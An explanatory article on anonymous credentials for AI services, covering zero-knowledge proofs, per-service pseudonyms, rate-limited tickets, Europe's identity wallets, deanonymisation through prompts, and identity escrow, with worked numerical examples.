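Cloudflare gives an example of how to prove that a hidden number is not negative. If the number is a balance of 12, the phone writes it in binary as 1100 and hides each digit separately. It then proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that eight times the first, four times the second, twice the third and the fourth add up to the hidden balance. Such a sum cannot be negative. A proof of age can apply the same method to the number of days since a person's eighteenth birthday.

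The cryptographer Tessaro describes two ways to build these proofs. General systems such as Google's Longfellow work with any document format, including the ones governments already sign, but are slow and complex. Signature schemes designed for the purpose, such as BBS, are much faster and simpler, but the issuer has to adopt them.

### A different pseudonym for each service

A forum that accepts anonymous proofs cannot tell whether 100 accounts belong to 100 people or to one. Some services need to recognise a returning user, for example to notice abnormal activity, so an IETF draft adds pseudonyms to BBS credentials. Ana's credential contains a secret number that she never shows, and her phone combines it with the service's name:

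pseudonym = (number derived from the service's name)^secret

Suppose Ana's secret is 7, the forum's name is converted to the number 2, and a dating site's name is converted to 6. Her pseudonym on each service is the remainder when the service's number, raised to the power of her secret, is divided by 23. On the forum, 2⁷ = 128 gives 13. On the dating site, 6⁷ = 279,936 gives 3. Her pseudonym is 13 whenever she returns to the forum, so she can have only one account there. With numbers of realistic size, the two services cannot work out that her pseudonyms come from the same secret.

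Ana also has to prove that she knows the secret behind 13, or anyone could claim the pseudonym:

1. Her phone picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone answers 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it takes the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 4.
4. The forum checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 16.

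Someone who didn't know the 7 could prepare an answer to one challenge, but couldn't answer every challenge the forum might pick. The forum learns nothing about the 7, because the random 5 hides it. In the full scheme, the phone also proves that this secret is the one in the signed credential.

The IETF draft warns that anyone who learns the secret can follow its owner across every service. The issuer should therefore sign the secret without seeing it, as it would a token. Services can limit each person to one account only if the issuer gives each person only one secret, which a personhood credential is meant to ensure.

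### A limit that exposes only cheaters

The phone must never reuse the random 5. If it used the same number to answer a second challenge, the forum could subtract one answer from the other and calculate the secret. Designers of rate limits have used this weakness to penalize users who exceed the limit.

Suppose a service allows one request per ticket. For each ticket, Ana's phone draws a line through her secret, 7, with a new slope, here 3. The sums are now modulo 11:

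y = 7 + 3x

The content of the request determines x, and the phone has to supply the matching y. The first request gives the point (1, 10), which reveals nothing about the secret because every number from 0 to 10 fits with some slope. For example, a secret of 4 and a slope of 6 would give the same point.

If Ana uses the ticket again for a request with an x of 2, then y is 13, which leaves 2. Two points fix a line:

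slope = (2 − 10) ÷ (2 − 1) = −8, which is 3 modulo 11

secret = 10 − 3 = 7

The service can calculate a user's secret if she cheats, because cheating shows it two points on the same line. An honest user shows only one point on each of many lines, so she stays hidden.

### Buying model access without an account

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, apply this method to AI models. Vitalik Buterin is a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits money once, say $100, in a contract on the blockchain and registers a hash of her secret. If a request can cost at most 20 cents, the deposit covers 500 numbered tickets. With each request, her phone proves in zero knowledge that

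(ticket number + 1) × maximum cost ≤ deposit + refunds so far

where the numbering starts at 0. If requests really cost 5 cents each, she gets 15 cents back every time, and the $100 lasts for nearly 2,000 of them. The AI company knows that somebody has paid for each request, but not who, or whether two requests came from the same person.

A user who spends a ticket twice exposes her secret, which lets the company take her deposit and link her past requests. Her phone computes every ticket's slope from the secret and the ticket number, so the company can use the secret to recognise all her other tickets. This could also happen to a user who didn't mean to cheat, because a phone restored from an old backup might reuse a ticket by accident.

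Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit to penalize users who keep to the limit but break the rules, perhaps by asking for help with a weapon. The company can have this deposit destroyed but cannot keep it, so it has no financial reason to accuse people falsely. They leave open how the contract would find the right deposit when nobody can link a ticket to a deposit. Even if it could, a rich offender would treat the loss as a fee for breaking the rules.

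The IETF's version, Anonymous Credit Tokens, needs no blockchain. The service signs a credential with a hidden balance. At each request, the user's phone proves that the balance is high enough, and the service returns a new credential with a lower balance, which it can't see. The service can ban a user by not returning a new credential. An AI company could sell these credits by card, and it would know that Ana had bought 1,000 requests without knowing which requests were hers.

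Checking these credentials adds little delay. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew one, while a model takes seconds to answer. A bigger restriction is that the issuer and the service must share a secret key. That suits a company that issues its own credits better than a government whose credential many services should accept.

### What people can use in 2026

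Apple already runs AI for users it does not identify. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple uses Privacy Pass to admit people to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI for its devices, without linking their activity to their identity. Chrome uses it to hide network addresses, and Kagi uses it for private searches. Signal uses a related kind of credential for private groups, according to OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification*.

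These systems work partly because a few parties agreed in advance whom to trust. Apple's tokens for websites also rely on the manufacturer vouching for the device, and Mozilla objects that this would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few companies. Mozilla's own design, PACT, which is still a sketch, would let any site vouch for a user who has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. Other sites would learn only that the user is within their limit. Because they could not see who had vouched for her, they would at first have to trust every user only as much as one vouched for by the site they trust least.

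The newer credentials are also unfinished. Apple and Cloudflare engineers are drafting one, described in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026). Cloudflare and Google were exploring credit tokens to limit AI agents, according to *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* (Schlesinger). A team has built a demonstration of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, but without the penalty for cheaters.

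People who want to use the leading models anonymously mostly go through an intermediary. Open Anonymity, an open-source project, gives users blind-signed tickets that they exchange for single-use API keys. The model's developer sees a key and a prompt, but no account belonging to the user. But the service also looks similar to the resellers through which Chinese companies copied Claude, and a rule against resale could shut it down.

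Identity companies are using the same tools to limit what they themselves know. Persona has described a design for age checks that lets it bill clients without seeing which client is collecting a result. That would address the worry that one vendor knows several of the services a person uses, though Persona would still handle the evidence of age.

### Europe's identity wallets

The European Union plans to offer its whole population a digital identity wallet, an app for documents such as identity cards and driving licences. EU law requires every member state to provide one by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official now expects the launch in the first half of 2027, and the European Commission is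 still developing the certification requirements.

The law requires that issuers be unable to track what people do with their documents, and that the wallet enable techniques that ensure unlinkability. But *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) explains that the current design uses ordinary signatures. To stop services from matching users by their signatures, the issuer can sign a batch of copies, each with a different signature, and the wallet shows each copy once.

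This protects Ana from two services that pool their records, but not from a service that works with the issuer. If the government signed 50 copies for her, it can keep a list of the signatures. When an AI company hands over the signature it received, the government can look up her name. Anonymous credentials would prevent that, because the company would never receive a signature to hand over.

Flamini and colleagues give two reasons why the wallets don't use zero-knowledge proofs. High-security identity documents may use only approved cryptographic methods, which do not include these proofs, and the secure chips in phones do not support them. They add that most uses of the identity card, such as opening a bank account, require a name anyway. They would introduce the proofs first in online age checks, which need more privacy and less security.

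Flamini and colleagues also say that cryptographers have now solved the chip problem. By their rough estimate, a proof that works with today's chips takes about 350 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for one that works with better-suited hardware. Another new method hides which country issued the document, which would otherwise reveal a user's likely citizenship. The researchers design such systems themselves, so they may be optimistic, but delays that short would hardly bother anyone signing up for a chatbot. The remaining task is to agree on standards, and a European one is under way.

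In 2024 the digital rights organisation epicenter.works found that the wallet's technical framework fell short of the law on several points. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that, as the deadline approached, civil society groups still warned that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The risk is greatest if services start asking for a wallet before it supports anonymous proofs, because they will build their systems around the documents they can already read.

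### What prompts and payments give away

Chaum's claim covers only the messages that the cryptography produces, not the text that people type. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI company could identify who wrote anonymous prompts by comparing them with conversations it already held under known identities. The study used two collections of real conversations and treated the most recent quarter of each as anonymous. Software converted every conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the older conversation that most closely matched each anonymous one.

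Among people with a history on file, the method correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of programmers who used coding agents and up to about 10 per cent of general chatbot users. In both cases, Pham and colleagues allowed a false match for one in ten people who had no history. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style did little to prevent identification, because a single recognisable conversation is enough.

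The result for programmers is based on only about 30 people with a history, many of whom probably kept returning to the same project. False matches are also a problem. Suppose 10,000 people send anonymous prompts to a chatbot, and the company has a history for 1,000 of them. At the rates for the general chatbot, the company would correctly identify 100 people and match 900 strangers to somebody else's name. Such a match is poor evidence for a court, but it is enough for a company or a police force to start investigating someone, perhaps the wrong person.

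These results also came from a simple method. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes separate research in which AI agents used a handful of anonymous comments to work out where people live and what they do, then searched for them online. A person who wants to stay anonymous with a chatbot therefore has to watch what she tells it, which is difficult if she wants advice about her own life.

The company could run the model on hardware that hides prompts even from its own staff. This would leave it with much less information that could identify users, but its staff could not review suspected misuse. Monitoring has exposed most of the serious misuse that AI companies have reported.

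Payments and timing also leak information. A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that a deposit on a public blockchain is visible to everyone, and that an exchange that has checked the depositor's identity can often name her. A former Hugging Face engineer added there that the length of answers and the time a model takes to begin them could help a company group one person's requests. He suggested charging fixed prices for a few standard sizes of request, which he expected to cost users 20 to 40 per cent more. He also found that a later version of the proposal let the server link all of a user's requests, because each one carried a value that the server had signed during the previous request. Crapis corrected the mistake, but a company that made it in a live service could expose its users without the company or the users noticing.

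If Ana sends every anonymous request from her home connection, the AI company can group them by network address, which can undo her other privacy protections. She needs a relay that hides her address, run by somebody who does not share records with the company.

### Lent credentials and lasting bans

Stronger privacy makes credentials easier to share unnoticed, as Flamini and colleagues acknowledge. If a service cannot link two visits made with the same credential, it cannot detect that they came from different cities. The usual remedy is to tie the credential to a secret in the phone's secure chip so that nobody can copy it, but the owner can still hand over the phone or answer requests on someone else's behalf. A rate limit of, for example, 100 requests a day per credential at least caps the damage, because the lender and the borrower have to share those requests.

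Bans are harder to enforce when users are not named. The IETF notes that when a website turns away the holder of a Privacy Pass token, that person can go back to the issuer for another. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for AI agents and other bots, says that it does not support lists of banned users. With service-specific pseudonyms, a company can permanently refuse a banned user's pseudonym. But if users have to show their pseudonym with every request, all of a user's prompts end up in one file, which may reveal who that user is.

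A company could combine pseudonyms with credentials that carry a hidden balance. Ana would show her pseudonym when she enrolled and receive a credential. Her later requests would not include the pseudonym. If one of them broke the rules, the company would decline to renew her credential, and if she tried to enrol again, it would see that her pseudonym had already been used.

One weakness is that Ana can lose her secret along with her phone. If the issuer gives her a new one, every service will treat her as a new person and all her bans will lapse. If she must recover the old one, she needs a backup that nobody else can read, and many people will lose that too. An issuer that kept copies of everyone's secrets could restore them, but it could also compute everyone's pseudonyms.

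The other weakness is that the company has to judge each request as it arrives, while Cloudflare observes that an attack may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic exposed the copying of Claude by connecting accounts that shared payment methods and timing. With anonymous credits, Anthropic might still notice tens of thousands of similar prompts, but it could not tell which customers had sent them or close their accounts. It could charge more for each suspicious request so that a copier's balance ran out sooner, but honest researchers who asked something similar would also be charged more.

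### A name that only a court can open

Suppose a user gets an AI model's help working on a dangerous virus, and the company notices a week later. By then it has renewed her credential many times, and the police don't have her name. Identity escrow is meant for this case. With each request, the user's phone encrypts her name so that only an escrow holder, not the company, can read it, and proves in zero knowledge that the name matches the one on her signed document. The company stores the encrypted name. If a court agrees that the offence is serious enough, the escrow holder decrypts the name attached to that request.

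Several bodies can share the key, using the same kind of line that exposes cheaters. If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, working modulo 11, a court could hold the point (1, 10), a data protection authority (2, 2) and an independent ombudsman (3, 5). Any two of them can calculate the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. In better versions, each holder performs part of the decryption, so they can decrypt one name without assembling a key that decrypts them all.

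| | Who can learn a name | What investigators object to | What privacy advocates object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escrow | Nobody, unless the user gives herself away | A grave offence may leave no name at all | Little |
| One holder, opened by court order | The holder, and anyone who steals or seizes its key | Little | One key exposes everybody, and a later government can change the rules |
| Several holders acting jointly | Enough of the holders together | Delay in an emergency, and holders who refuse | The holders may all answer to the same government |

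Opponents of any escrow argue that a system that can name people will be put to new uses, as identity records have been. They can also point to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 so that it could decrypt phone calls with keys held by two federal agencies. A researcher found a way around the escrow the next year, and the project failed. An escrow of names can also be evaded, because a criminal who borrows a credential leaves the lender's name in it.

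Supporters reply that a society will not tolerate anonymous access for long if it cannot trace anyone even after a mass poisoning. They can also point out that under escrow, the police have to start with a suspicious request and ask who sent it. When a company ties accounts to passports, the police can instead start with a person and ask for everything she wrote. With escrow, they could do that only by opening every sealed name, which independent holders could refuse to do.

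The holders' independence therefore matters more than their number. The two agencies that share the record in China's system for tracing AI agents belong to the same state. A better system would include a holder outside the government, publish how many names the holders open, and notify each person whose name was opened once the investigation allows it. Companies would also delete old sealed names so that nobody could open them later.

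Escrow is easiest to justify for trusted access to risky capabilities. A professional body could vet a security tester instead of the AI company and issue a credential that shows she is qualified but keeps her name sealed. She would be less exposed than she is today, although a group of a few hundred testers is small enough that her prompts could identify her. Escrow is harder to justify for ordinary chat, because many people use a free account under an invented name and compulsory escrow would make them easier to trace.
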